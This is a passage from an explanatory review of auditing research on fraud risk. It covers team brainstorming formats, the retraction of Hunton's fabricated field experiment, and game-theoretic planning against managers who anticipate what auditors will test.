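The result is consistent with the experiments on the fraud triangle because the parts being rated are different. Incentive and opportunity can both be high at an honest company, so an auditor can easily rate them high. The likelihood of a particular fraud is nearly always low, so an auditor who rates it separately will usually give a low rating even to the schemes that would do the most damage.

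### Adding a fourth side

Some critics think the triangle leaves out a cause of fraud. In 2004, David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson proposed a "fraud diamond" with capability as a fourth side, meaning the traits someone needs to carry out a fraud, such as intelligence, ego and immunity to stress. An incentive such as a bonus and an opportunity such as a weak board matter less if nobody in the company could keep false records consistent for years.

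In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015) had 89 auditors assess fraud risk at a company whose chief executive posed either a low or a high risk. Each auditor used a practice aid based on either the fraud triangle or the fraud diamond. Those who used the diamond rated fraud risk significantly higher.

Boyle and colleagues reasonably call the higher ratings more conservative, but they report a general rise, which doesn't help auditors tell honest clients from dishonest ones. Capability is a likely source of this problem because most chief executives are intelligent, confident and good under stress, so auditors will find it at many honest companies. Hermanson was also testing a model he had helped to create, although random assignment gives some protection against bias.

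The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together. The results gave initial support to three groups instead of four: pressure, opportunity, and a broad capability group that included attitude and rationalization. The auditors apparently did not distinguish between a chief executive's attitude and abilities. If so, two of the ratings on a four-rating form would record the same impression of the chief executive.

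## Fraud brainstorming by audit teams

Ratings, checklists and scoring formulas mostly help one auditor to judge alone, but the people on an audit team know different things about the client. Suppose the partner knows that a furniture chain has to renew a bank loan in March. The senior knows that the chain earns rebates from its suppliers and that managers estimate them at year end. A junior who spent a week in the purchasing office has seen suppliers disputing the rebate figures by email. Each fact is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest that managers may be inventing rebates to raise profit before they meet the bank. The discussion that SAS 99 requires gives the team a chance to connect these facts.

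### How a session runs

When the requirement was new, the accounting professors Mark Beasley and Greg Jenkins explained in the Journal of Accountancy how to run a session. The leader sends out an agenda and asks everyone to bring a list of ways the accounts could be false. Some firms also have staff fill in the fraud checklist beforehand. At the meeting, everyone gets to speak, and nobody may criticize an idea while the team is still collecting them. If the team runs out of ideas about how warehouse staff could steal goods, the leader might ask how buyers could send orders to an unauthorized address. The team then weighs the ideas and agrees on the risks.

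The team then has to design tests for the risks it has identified. Landis, Jerris and Braswell (2008), in *Better Brainstorming*, describe an international firm whose teams rate the likelihood of each risk as high, medium or low and then design procedures for it. A memo records who took part, the risks, the reasons for the ratings and the planned tests. PCAOB inspectors use the memo to guide their questions about what the team did.

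The Texas accountants' society, TSCPA (2015), recommends that at least the lead partner, the review partner and everyone from senior manager down to the auditor in charge of the fieldwork attend, and ideally junior staff and tax professionals too. According to Beasley and Jenkins, groups of seven or fewer finish faster and are harder for one person to dominate, while groups of twelve or more come up with more ideas but leave some members silent. On a very large audit, the team can meet by business segment and then send representatives to a joint meeting.

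### Why groups lose ideas

Psychologists have consistently found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer different ideas than the same people working alone. Part of the reason is that they have to wait to speak. In a one-hour meeting of eight people, each person can talk for an average of seven and a half minutes. For the rest of the hour they listen while holding on to their own ideas, and they may forget one or decide that the conversation has moved on. If they worked separately, each could think for the full hour without interruption.

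Fear of judgment also keeps auditors from sharing some ideas. A new staff member who wonders aloud whether the chief executive is lying does so in front of people who will later review that person's performance. Beasley and Jenkins warn that a manager who laughs or rolls her eyes can quickly discourage a junior from contributing, so they want no criticism while the team collects ideas.

Some team members make less effort because they expect others to make up for it, which psychologists call free riding or social loafing. An auditor with four other clients may do this, as may a tax specialist who stops listening when the discussion turns to inventory.

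Audit teams are also hierarchical, so deference to the partner is a particular danger. If the partner opens by naming revenue as the main risk, the others may spend the meeting refining ideas about revenue and never mention rebates. Time budgets make this worse, since agreeing with the partner is the quickest way to finish.

Audit teams usually brainstorm in an open discussion, where people speak as ideas occur to them. In a round robin, members first write down their ideas in silence and then present them in turn, so nobody can dominate. Beasley and Jenkins expected this format to be somewhat less spontaneous and generally to produce fewer ideas, unless the leader invites more ideas after the last turn. In electronic brainstorming, members type their ideas into shared software, often anonymously, and don't have to wait for each other.

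Members of a nominal group work alone, and someone then pools their lists and removes the duplicates. Three people will nearly always think of more ideas than one person would, even without talking, so researchers measure what discussion adds by comparing a team of three with a nominal group of three.

### Fewer ideas, but more good ones

*Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) is the best-known experiment on audit teams. It compared the ideas and risk ratings auditors produced for a client on their own with those they produced after meeting as a team.

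Carpenter's teams came up with fewer ideas overall, as psychologists would have predicted. But they had more good fraud ideas than their members had produced alone, including some that no member had listed before the meeting. Desai (2015) reports in *The Effects of Group Brainstorming on the Auditor's Search for Potential Misstatements* that the teams identified more of the actual frauds and fewer things that were not frauds.

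Invented figures for a team of four show how both results can hold at once.

| | Ideas listed | Duplicates | Different ideas | Ideas that fit the real fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate lists, pooled | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| One meeting | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The team leaves the meeting with four fewer ideas, but the share that fits the fraud rises from 23% to 44%. Weeding out poor ideas has some value in itself. In Simon's experiment on the Precision Equipment case, each suspected fraud that didn't match the real scheme came with about one more ineffective test. But a team can also talk itself out of an unusual idea that is right.

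Carpenter reports that teams rated fraud risk significantly higher after the session than their members had individually before it, especially when fraud was present. That pattern is better evidence that brainstorming helps than an equal rise in every rating would be. Pincus's questionnaire and Asare and Wright's checklist were both associated with lower fraud risk ratings for a fraudulent company, so brainstorming did better than either on this measure.

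A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of considering the case twice. An auditor will probably notice something new the second time, even when working alone. Later studies used nominal groups, which are a better check.

### Pooled lists against live teams

*Internal Auditors' Fraud Judgments* (Carpenter, Reimers and Fretwell, 2011) found much the same pattern among internal auditors. Groups that talked identified fewer fraud risks than nominal groups, whose members worked alone, but more good ones. So discussion seems to have improved the quality of the ideas beyond the effect of having several people involved.

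Chen, Trotman and Zhou (2015), in *Nominal versus Interacting Electronic Fraud Brainstorming in Hierarchical Audit Teams*, reached a different conclusion about quality. The participants were 111 managers and seniors from two of the four largest accounting firms, working in teams of mixed rank. Some teams exchanged ideas electronically, and others were nominal. The simpler task was to list fraud risk factors, and the harder one was to generate fraud hypotheses, which are specific accounts of how someone might have falsified the figures.

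Nominal teams produced a significantly larger number of different risk factors and hypotheses than live teams, and their hypotheses were also better. Chen and colleagues traced the gap in hypotheses to loafing by the less experienced auditors, who contributed less when they could see a manager contributing. In live teams, these auditors' step-by-step mental simulations of how a fraud would work were also poorly developed.

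Social loafing during brainstorming also affects the rest of the audit, because a senior who has never thought through a fraud scheme will find it harder to choose a test for it. In the nominal format, team members work alone before pooling their ideas, so a senior has to come up with some.

Talking improved quality in two experiments and reduced it in a third. This may be because Carpenter's auditors had already worked on the case alone before they met, so they arrived with ideas and couldn't coast as easily. People may also find it easier to loaf in front of a screen than across a table. The experiments may also have scored quality differently. For instance, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation*, compared types of discussion by the material frauds that auditors came up with, a narrower standard than a plausible idea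 about risk.

The two results are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory. A team can have everyone write a list alone, collect the lists so that nothing is lost, and then meet to debate them. This keeps the advantage that Chen and colleagues found in working alone and allows for the new ideas that Carpenter's teams had in conversation. Beasley and Jenkins recommended similar "homework" before any of these experiments were run.

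### Typing instead of talking

Software should reduce the time people spend waiting to speak, since everyone can type at once. Lynch, Murthy and Engle (2009) found that teams brainstorming by computer were significantly more effective at generating relevant fraud risks than teams meeting face to face. In *Why computer-mediated communication improves the effectiveness of fraud brainstorming*, Smith (formerly Lynch), Murthy and Engle (2012) coded the records of those sessions to find out why. Landis and colleagues suggest that brainstorming by computer helps because nobody is interrupted and people feel less inhibited at a distance.

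Cockrell and Stone's *Team discourse explains media richness and anonymity effects* (2011), an experiment on 63 student teams, suggests the opposite. Seventeen teams met in person, and the rest worked electronically, either anonymously or under their own names. The teams that met in person had more and better discussions and identified more of the fraud cues. Their discussions were more inhibited than the anonymous teams', but also more focused and less narcissistic. The amount of discussion fully accounted for the differences in the teams' risk assessments.

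That last finding may help explain the conflict. If what matters is how much the members exchange, software helps when it saves them from waiting to speak and hurts when typing slows them down. Members hardly wait in a team of three but wait a long time in a team of fifteen. Inhibition is also less clearly a fault than the usual advice assumes, since the face-to-face teams were more inhibited than the anonymous ones but did better.

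Adding structure to brainstorming software does not seem to help. *The Impact of a structured electronic interacting brainstorming platform* (2022) compared a platform that sorted ideas into trees by topic with one that listed them in order of arrival. Psychologists had given reasons to expect sorting to help, but it improved neither the number nor the quality of the teams' fraud hypotheses. It narrowed the performance gap between managers and seniors only because managers did worse with the sorted version.

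Perhaps the categories interrupted the managers' thinking. An experienced auditor imagining a fraud connects its parts across the company, such as a bonus, a friendly distributor and a rented warehouse. Entering the bonus under one heading on the screen and the warehouse under another breaks those connections. Seniors make fewer of them, which would explain why the structure did not hinder them.

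### Checklists in the meeting

Checklists also add structure, but practitioners disagree about who should have a copy. Landis and colleagues recommend giving one only to the leader, as a guide to the discussion. They reason that people take their own ideas more seriously than other people's, and treat an item on a printed list as somebody else's idea. In their view, this explains why Asare and Wright's auditors rated the risk lower when they had a checklist. They argue that members are less likely to underestimate an item such as "large sales just before year end" if the team comes up with it in discussion.

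In Alon and Dwyer's experiment, groups with a list of risk factors made better decisions, which suggests that giving members the list does not harm the discussion. But the result does not refute Landis and colleagues, because the experiment included no groups in which only the leader had the list, and such groups might have done even better.

Both camps agree that the list should not limit the discussion. Landis and colleagues advise teams to explore one item fully before moving to the next, citing evidence that groups that spend long enough on a topic can match the output of people working alone. They also want the leader to let the team discuss things that are not on the list. A team that works through 40 items in an hour has 90 seconds for each, which leaves little time for more than a yes or no.

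### What a group exaggerates

Discussion can correct one member's mistake, but it tends to strengthen a leaning that most members share. Psychologists find this strengthening particularly when nobody can show which answer is right, which is the case when an audit team assesses fraud risk during planning.

Desai tested for it by varying two sides of the fraud triangle. Auditors read about a company with high or low pressure on its managers and many or few opportunities for fraud, and worked alone or in teams of three. Every version contained the same number of potential misstatements, but auditors found significantly more of them, and rated fraud risk higher, when pressure was high and opportunities were few than when pressure was low and opportunities were many. The difference was significantly larger among teams.

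Teams have some reason to lean toward pressure, because managers under enough pressure can override controls and so create an opportunity that auditors didn't see. But Desai cites earlier work in which managers who were good at finding excuses exploited weak controls regardless of the pressure they faced. A team whose discussion leads it to worry less about a client with no bonus scheme or debts could miss that kind of manager, and it would be more confident in its mistake than any one member had been.

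Groups may also be worse than individuals at allowing for how rare fraud is. Desai describes research by Hinsz and colleagues (2008) on problems that involve a base rate, which is how common something is in general. When individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it even more. The auditors and students in Eilifsen and colleagues' experiments greatly overestimated the probability of fraud, so a discussion might well push such estimates further from the truth.

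Whether this is bad depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Beasley and Jenkins worry that teams will decide the risk is high on every audit, do a lot of needless work and perhaps accuse somebody unfairly. Landis and colleagues would rather make use of the tendency. They note that partners usually see a given risk as more serious than managers and junior staff do, and suggest including a partner in the evaluation so that the group drifts toward caution. Carpenter's results partly support them, since ratings rose most where there was fraud. But because fraud is rare, even a small rise in the ratings of honest companies affects many audits.

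### Sessions on real audits

Early practice fell short of the advice. According to Landis and colleagues, the PCAOB reported in 2007 that some teams had held no brainstorming session, others had held it after they finished planning, and key members had sometimes missed it.

The fullest evidence on real brainstorming sessions comes from a survey by Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010), *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*. Experienced auditors at the four largest firms and one other international firm each described the session held on a recent audit, covering 179 audits in total. The audit team had detected fraud in 24% of them, according to strategy+business' *How to Make Brainstorming Pay Off*. That share is surprisingly high, probably because it includes small thefts as well as false accounts, or because auditors tended to choose a memorable audit to describe.

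Brazel and colleagues scored the quality of a session on who attended and how openly they spoke, how it was structured and timed, and how much effort the team put in. The score draws on 21 recommended practices, such as bringing in specialists in fraud or information technology, welcoming contributions from every member, leaving enough time to prepare, and using an agenda or checklist. The benefits appeared once a team followed about 10 or 11 of these practices, according to *Study Finds Brainstorming Rules Can Lead to Real-World Success in Business Settings*, a release from Brazel's university, NC State.

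The quality of brainstorming sessions varied considerably, even among the largest firms. In about 40% of sessions, neither a partner nor a specialist led the discussion, and those discussions tended to lose focus. Senior people contributed more than junior ones, perhaps because junior staff deferred to them or left the work to others, but senior people also know more. The most effective sessions took place early in audit planning.

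The main question was whether a good session makes the audit respond more strongly to risk. Let $R$ be the team's fraud risk assessment, $Q$ the quality of the session and $T$ the amount of fraud-related testing. A simple version of the relationship is

$$T = a + bR + cQ + d(R \times Q)$$

If $d$ is positive, a given rise in assessed risk increases testing more after a good session than after a poor one. Suppose $Q$ is 0 for a poor session and 1 for a good one, $b$ is 2 hours, and $d$ is 6 hours. When the risk rating rises from 3 to 7, a team adds 8 hours of testing after a poor session and 32 hours after a good one.

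Brazel and colleagues found a positive relationship between risk assessments and testing, and some evidence that good brainstorming sessions tie the assessments more closely to red flags. In the university's release, Brazel said that teams that followed good brainstorming practices used surprise inventory counts and checks on sales, while weaker teams would "identify risk and then take no pursuant action". The link between assessments and testing is one of the more encouraging findings in the field, because earlier experiments had mostly failed to connect risk ratings with better tests.

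This is still only a correlation. A partner who prepares a session carefully probably plans the tests carefully too, and might have done so without the session. One person also described both the session and the testing on each audit, so a respondent who was proud of the audit may have overstated the quality of both.

Like red-flag checklists, the score has the weakness of counting every item equally, so an agenda counts as much as an open-minded partner. The survey results suggest this is wrong, because the benefits disappeared when the leader came in with well-known preconceptions, however many of the other practices the team followed.

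### Coaching the partner

The natural way to improve brainstorming therefore seems to be through the leader, but it is less obvious what the leader should do. Landis and colleagues want a partner to lead the session because average members of a group rise to the level of the best, and partners have the expertise and status that juniors look up to. However, that status also makes juniors keep quiet.

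In *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, Dennis and Johnstone gave partners guidance on how to lead brainstorming sessions and then looked at real sessions. Teams whose partners had the guidance showed more professional skepticism, talked more about how managers might commit fraud, and identified more fraud risks, including more new ones.

They did not plan more procedures overall, or more that were new or unpredictable. Dennis and Johnstone connect this to earlier experiments in which auditors struggled to respond to the risks they had found. So the guidance clearly improved the first of the four steps from red flag to detected fraud, but it had a much weaker effect on the response.

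More hopefully, the guidance was also associated with a change in the mix of responses, between those that altered the nature of the tests and those that altered only their extent or timing. A shift toward changing the nature of tests would be useful even if the total number of responses stayed the same. For example, suppose a team plans ten responses, and guidance raises the number that change the nature of a test from three to five. The team has replaced two larger samples with two different kinds of evidence, but a count of procedures would not show the improvement. Since the number of new procedures did not rise either, the teams were probably choosing differently among tests they already knew.

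A 2024 research review by Brazel, Carpenter and three colleagues also emphasizes the leader's role. In its summary of the review, the American Accounting Association lists partner leadership, naturally skeptical members and collaboration within the team among the factors that matter in a session. It also warns that structured brainstorming technology can reduce performance, which is consistent with the experiment on sorted ideas. A firm would therefore do better to spend money on training its partners than on software that files ideas under headings.

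### The field experiment without data

For about two years, auditors seemed to have much stronger evidence on how to run a brainstorming session. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (Hunton and Gold-Nöteberg, 2010) reported a randomized experiment on 150 real audit clients and 2,614 auditors, about 17 per client. James Hunton was a prominent professor at Bentley University, and Anna Gold worked at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. The paper appeared in *The Accounting Review*, one of the field's leading journals.

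The paper compared open discussion, round robin and nominal groups. Open discussion produced the fewest distinct fraud risks and the smallest increase in planned audit hours. The other two formats did about equally well, and both led to more changes in the nature and timing of tests. No other study combined real audits, random assignment and a measure of what teams did with their ideas.

A reader noticed that the sample reportedly came from 150 American offices of one accounting firm, which was a rather high number. According to *Accounting fraud paper retracted for “misstatement”* on Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks withdrawn research, Hunton said the firm had misinformed him and the 150 included foreign offices, but the data were unaffected. He and Gold offered a correction. The editors rejected it and asked for more information about the study, but Hunton said a confidentiality agreement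 with the firm prevented him from supplying it.

Counting foreign offices did not obviously solve the problem. An anonymous commenter on the blog used a commercial database to count offices that audited at least one company registered with the SEC, and found that no large firm had more than 134 worldwide. Excluding the bigger clients, as the paper had done, reduced the maximum to 92. A firm can't supply one listed client from each of 150 offices if only 92 of its offices have a suitable client. SAS 99's comparison of sales with production capacity relies on the same reasoning.

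The journal retracted the paper in November 2012 because the authors were "unable to provide supporting information requested by the editor and publisher". Gold said she had not handled the data and did not know which firm had supplied them. Hunton resigned from Bentley the next month, citing family and health reasons.

That November a confidential informant also took the matter to Bentley. Judith Malone, the university's ethics officer, led the investigation, and Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* quotes her report. Investigators found many summary spreadsheets like those Hunton had shared with co-authors, but no completed questionnaires or anything else they could call original data. They contacted each accounting firm that might have taken part, and none found any evidence that it had supplied the data or had a research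 relationship with him.

In July 2014 Bentley University concluded that Hunton, acting alone, had falsified the data in this paper and in another about managers' ethical example and the quality of earnings. *Statement from Provost Michael J. Page* cleared the co-authors of both papers, who had accepted the data because of Hunton's international reputation. The investigators concluded that he may also have destroyed evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). Through his lawyer, Hunton maintained that the data behind some of his other papers were valid.

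Malone's report called all of Hunton's research at Bentley suspect, and journals re-examined it. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions of his work. Hunton did not co-author the experiments by Carpenter, Lynch, Trotman, Chen, or Alon and Dwyer, or the survey by Brazel and colleagues, so his misconduct does not affect their data.

It does remove the support for several claims about format. One is that round robin works as well as pooling separate lists. Beasley and Jenkins recommended round robin to keep some members from dominating, but they expected it to yield fewer ideas, and they based their advice on general experience with groups, not on a test on audits. Another is that open discussion is the worst of the three formats. Chen and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a live team lists fewer risks than a nominal one, but their teams worked electronically and none used round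 robin.

The most important gap in the evidence is whether changing the format of brainstorming sessions changes the tests auditors perform on real audits. Brazel and colleagues link good sessions to testing, but their score measures many things besides format, and they did not assign format at random. Dennis and Johnstone varied how partners led the sessions, not the format. Hoffman and Zimbelman found in an experiment that group brainstorming led auditors to more effective plans, but they compared groups with individuals rather than one group format with another.

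The retraction leaves open whether some formats work better than others. The claims could be true, since Hunton presumably invented results that his colleagues would find believable, which also makes them easy to keep repeating. *The Accounting Review* article had 24 citations when the journal withdrew it. *Self regulation of the academic accounting literature* urges everyone who cited Hunton's papers to check their own work and restate it where necessary, and asks editors to publish the new analyses. Firms that took advice from those papers also need to check their audit manuals.

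## Planning for a manager who anticipates the audit

Planning for fraud differs from planning for error because dishonest managers try to anticipate what their auditors will check. A clerk miscounts stock where the work is dull or the system is confusing, regardless of what the auditor intends to check. But a manager who wants to overstate stock, and has noticed that the auditors count only warehouses holding more than $1 million of goods, will record nonexistent goods at a smaller one. Auditors can estimate the risk of error in an account from past errors there, but the risk of fraud depends partly on whether the manager expects them to test the account.

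### What managers can learn about their auditors

Managers go through an audit every year and see which documents the auditors request, which sites they visit and which explanations satisfy them. They can also read the auditing standards. According to the *2024 fraud thematic review* (2025) by CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, most auditors identified no fraud risks beyond the two that the standard requires, revenue recognition and management override, both of which a manager could have predicted.

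One of CPAB's cases involves a group with 84 subsidiaries, each too small to matter alone. The auditors examined one in full and tested revenue at 17 others. They treated the risk at the remaining 66 as remote, on the unstated assumption that the group's controls worked. CPAB does not allege fraud, but a manager who knew which 18 subsidiaries the auditors had chosen could have put a false number in one of the others.

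The University of Florida (2025) describes research in which young auditors found it somewhat suspicious when clients were slow, disorganized or aggressive, but were anxious about following up. Experienced client managers knew about this reluctance and took advantage of it.

Managers may choose the type of fraud with the auditor in mind. In an experiment reported in *Error or Fraud?*, 58 corporate managers preferred to leave expenses out of the accounts because they thought an omission would look less deliberate than a false entry, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* (2023), a review of 40 fraud studies, reports that auditors do tend to see omissions as less intentional.

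Managers can also control some red flags. Simon cites work by Wilks and Zimbelman in which auditors thought that managers could manipulate signs of attitude more easily than signs of incentive. For example, a finance director can be courteous to auditors during the few weeks of an audit, but can't easily hide a bonus scheme from an auditor who reads the contracts.

### A game with two accounts

Suppose an auditor has time to thoroughly test only one of two accounts, A and B. The manager can misstate A, misstate B or stay honest. The manager gains 10 from a misstatement in A that the auditor misses and 6 from one in B. If the auditor finds the misstatement, the manager loses 20. A manager who stays honest gains and loses nothing.

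Account A is more tempting to misstate, so a checklist would reasonably rate it as riskier. If the auditor always follows the checklist and examines A, the manager loses 20 by misstating A but gains 6 by misstating B. The manager therefore misstates B, even though the checklist correctly identified the more tempting account.

Now suppose the auditor tests A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The manager's average payoffs are

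$$\text{Misstate A: } 10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

$$\text{Misstate B: } 6p - 20(1-p) = 26p - 20$$

Misstating A loses money on average when $p$ is above 1/3, and misstating B does when $p$ is below 10/13, or about 77%. Between those limits, the manager does best by reporting honestly.

| Chance that the auditor tests A | Payoff from misstating A | Payoff from misstating B | Manager's best choice |
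|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −20 | 6 | Misstate B |
| 90% | −17 | 3.4 | Misstate B |
| 60% | −8 | −4.4 | Stay honest |
| 50% | −5 | −7 | Stay honest |
| 20% | 4 | −14.8 | Misstate A |

Tossing a coin each year to choose which account to test would be enough to deter the manager, and the auditor would do no more work than before. Misstating both accounts doesn't help the manager, because the auditor always tests one of them. The auditor also doesn't need exact figures for the manager's gains and losses, because a wide range of testing probabilities would deter the manager.

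### When a random choice stops working

The calculation assumes that testing an account always exposes a misstatement there. If a test succeeds only with probability $d$, the manager's expected payoff is $10 - 30pd$ from misstating A and $6 - 26(1-p)d$ from misstating B. With a test that works 70% of the time, the auditor has to test A between 48% and 67% of the time to make both frauds unprofitable. If the test works less than about 56% of the time, no mix can do this. So choosing the account at random won't deter a manager who knows that the auditor will match invoices to forged shipping documents and accept them.

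It also assumes that the manager knows the probabilities. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) discuss the same assumption in the standard model of tax audits. In some experiments, people reported less income after an audit. Researchers call this the "bomb-crater effect", after the idea that a second bomb won't land in the same crater, and often attribute it to a mistaken belief that a second audit in a row is very unlikely. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin to decide what to test and tested A last year, and the manager thinks the chance of another test there is only 20%. Misstating A then looks worth 4 to the manager but is really worth −5. The manager commits the fraud, and the auditor finds it half the time.

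The manager may also lose something by reporting honestly. If reporting the true figures would mean losing a bonus worth 5, the auditor has to test A between 50% and 58% of the time to deter fraud. If the bonus is worth 7, no mix of tests is enough, and the auditor needs time to test both accounts. Red flags about pressure are therefore still useful in the game, because the auditor can use them to judge when one test a year isn't enough.

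Sticking to the plan is also hard. If it deters the manager, the auditor will find nothing wrong in B year after year, and a partner looking for savings will be tempted to drop the test.

In the United States, PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, now AS 2301, requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability when they select procedures from year to year. The examples in PCAOB's *AU 316.53*, which comes from SAS 99, include counting cash by surprise and observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations. An unannounced count soon becomes predictable, however, if auditors repeat it at the same warehouse every March.

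### Neglect of the low-risk accounts

Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity*, had some people play auditors and others play managers in a game with several accounts. Without a prompt, the auditors put most of their resources into the accounts with a high risk of error, and the managers responded by overriding the low-risk accounts more often. When Bowlin asked some auditors to predict what the managers expected of them and how the managers would respond, those auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts.

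They did this mostly by spending more in total. Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, on which the article is based, reports that the extra resources went almost entirely to low-risk accounts. Auditors given a bigger budget spent more overall, but the relative effect of the prompt didn't change. A limited budget therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason auditors neglected low-risk accounts. They apparently hadn't considered how a manager would respond to their plan.

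In this game, the auditors' opponents could profit by deceiving them. Real auditors deal mostly with honest managers, so they have even less reason to think about how a manager would exploit their audit plan.

### Hoffman and Zimbelman's experiment

Bowlin's players decided how much to spend on each account, but an auditor also has to choose a test that could expose the fraud. Hoffman and Zimbelman gave practicing audit managers a case with a high risk of fraud and asked them to change a standard set of tests. Simon reports that this was the same channel-stuffing case Asare and Wright used. Hoffman and Zimbelman scored the managers' plans against the changes that a panel of fraud experts judged effective.

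Hoffman and Zimbelman tested two ways of helping audit managers: strategic reasoning, in which auditors consider how the client may be concealing a fraud from them, and group brainstorming. Each led managers to make more effective changes to audit procedures than they made without either, a better result than most earlier experiments had found for risk ratings. Combining the methods was not significantly better than using one alone. In *How Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Can Help Auditors Detect Fraud* (2012), they explain that adding more people did not improve on one manager who had reasoned strategically, and that groups did not gain from reasoning strategically together.

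The two methods may overlap. If three managers discuss a case, one of them will probably ask how the client could hide the fraud, even without a prompt. Or the case may have offered so few effective changes that either method could find most of them.

If strategic reasoning works as well as group discussion, it is more efficient, because a one-hour meeting of three managers takes three hours of staff time. Auditing standards require the team discussion anyway, so the prompt to reason strategically might help most afterwards, when one person drafts the tests alone. It might also help in the meeting, because real teams include juniors who may leave the thinking to others, whereas Hoffman and Zimbelman's groups consisted of managers.

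The main weakness of the experiment is that it used only a high-risk case, so it can't show whether auditors who reason strategically leave the plan unchanged when the client is low-risk. This is a concern because in *Audit plans and fraud risk*, auditors prompted to be unconventional changed their plans regardless of the risk. Asking how a particular manager might hide a fraud is a more specific instruction and may work better, but testing that would require a low-risk case too.

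Changing how auditors assess risk may also help. In an experiment by Popova (2018), some auditors divided the risk of misstatement into error and fraud, while others used the traditional categories of inherent, control and fraud risk. The two groups were about equally sensitive to risk. However, those who separated error from fraud responded to a high fraud risk with more experienced staff and more tests that weren't in the standard program, though new tests aren't always effective.

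### From a manager's goals to a test

Simon's dissertation tried a more detailed prompt, based on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional strategy", which means predicting what people will do from their goals. Before listing possible frauds at Precision Equipment, the company in the channel-stuffing case, some auditors had to complete these steps:

1. Mark the financial ratios that differed from what they expected.
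2. List up to three goals that could lead the managers to commit fraud.
3. Write beside each goal the red flags and ratios that fit it.

An auditor might list the goal of continuing to meet sales targets alongside the managers' bonuses and the customers' slower payments. Together, these might lead the auditor to suspect channel stuffing.

| | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected frauds that matched the real scheme | 2.26 | 1.61 |
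| Share of suspected frauds that matched | 52% | 40% |
| All suspected frauds | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

Auditors who received the prompt listed about as many suspected frauds as the others, but more of their suspicions were correct. The increase in the number of correct suspicions is fairly robust, but the increase in the share that were correct is less so, since it was no longer significant when Simon left out the five auditors with less than a year's experience.

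Each correct suspicion was associated with about 0.8 more effective tests, so the prompt, which took ten minutes' work, may have added about half an effective test to an average of 3.7.

Simon also expected auditors to do better if they wrote down their predictions for eight ratios before seeing the year-end figures, but this didn't help. Among auditors with the prompt, those who wrote predictions found 2.00 matching frauds and those who didn't found 2.63, a difference that was not significant. Simon suggests that auditors may already form such expectations without being told to.

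Auditors don't seem to learn this way of thinking by becoming more senior. Simon describes research by Johnson and colleagues in which most audit partners reviewing cases did not consistently and successfully use an intentional strategy to detect fraud, though a computer model with similar rules detected fraud effectively.

### When managers expect a strategic auditor

Strategic planning could also prevent fraud, provided that managers know about it. Sealy and Simon (2025) tested this in *Preventing Fraudulent Financial Reporting with Reputational Signals of Strategic Auditors*. According to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025), managers who knew that auditors thought strategically saw a greater risk of being caught and were less likely to commit fraud. Managers saw fraud as less risky when auditors simply repeated last year's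 steps.

The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes three levels of reasoning in the study. In the warehouse example, a zero-order auditor follows the standard procedure and counts stock at the same large warehouses as last year. A first-order auditor considers how the manager might cheat and visits a small one. A second-order auditor also considers how the manager might react to those visits, perhaps by claiming the missing goods are on a truck between two sites, and asks for proof of delivery. Managers were less likely to commit fraud when they knew the auditor used either of the two higher levels.

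Sealy and Simon also found a drawback: managers expected to put more effort into hiding a fraud from a strategic auditor. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies commit fraud and auditors detect half, so ten frauds escape. If the signal reduces the frauds to 12 but better concealment cuts detection to 30%, about eight escape. If it reduces them only to 15, with the same 30% detection, about 10.5 escape, slightly more than before. Investors are better off in that last case only if they count the five prevented frauds, which they probably should.

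An earlier experiment suggests that the kind of test matters for deterrence. Qiu Chen, Khim Kelly and Steven Salterio asked 171 experienced managers to imagine that their own division faced a less rigorous audit than the year before. The managers then heard what auditors were doing in other divisions and had a chance to manipulate their own results. According to Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*, they manipulated less after hearing that auditors had started checking managers' claims with outside sources. They also manipulated less after hearing that auditors were both using larger samples and being more skeptical, but not after hearing about only one of these changes.

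Larger samples therefore look weak both for detecting fraud and for deterring it. The seniors in Hammersley and colleagues' study relied on them against a fraud that larger samples could not expose, and in this experiment they did little to deter managers. Changing the kind of evidence deterred managers even when it was unlikely to detect more.

In both deterrence experiments, however, the managers were describing or choosing conduct in a study, without risking their careers or prison. An auditor's reputation also has to match what managers see during the audit. Sealy and Simon think signals are especially valuable when a new partner takes over or when managers have little experience with the audit team. A manager who hears that an auditor is strategic but then watches the team count the same warehouses for three years will presumably stop worrying.

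### Cost, records and blame

Thinking about how a manager might anticipate the audit takes little time, but acting on it often takes much more. Simon's prompt took ten minutes, while an unannounced visit to a distant warehouse may take two people a day. Bowlin's players added work on low-risk accounts rather than just moving it from elsewhere, so a firm that followed them would have to charge the client more or accept less profit.

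Most of this extra work will find nothing, because most managers are honest and the others may have been deterred. A reviewer who judges staff by the misstatements they find will consider the time wasted. The Journal of Accountancy's review recommends that supervisors praise justified skepticism even when it finds no misstatement, and avoid lowering staff evaluations because of it.

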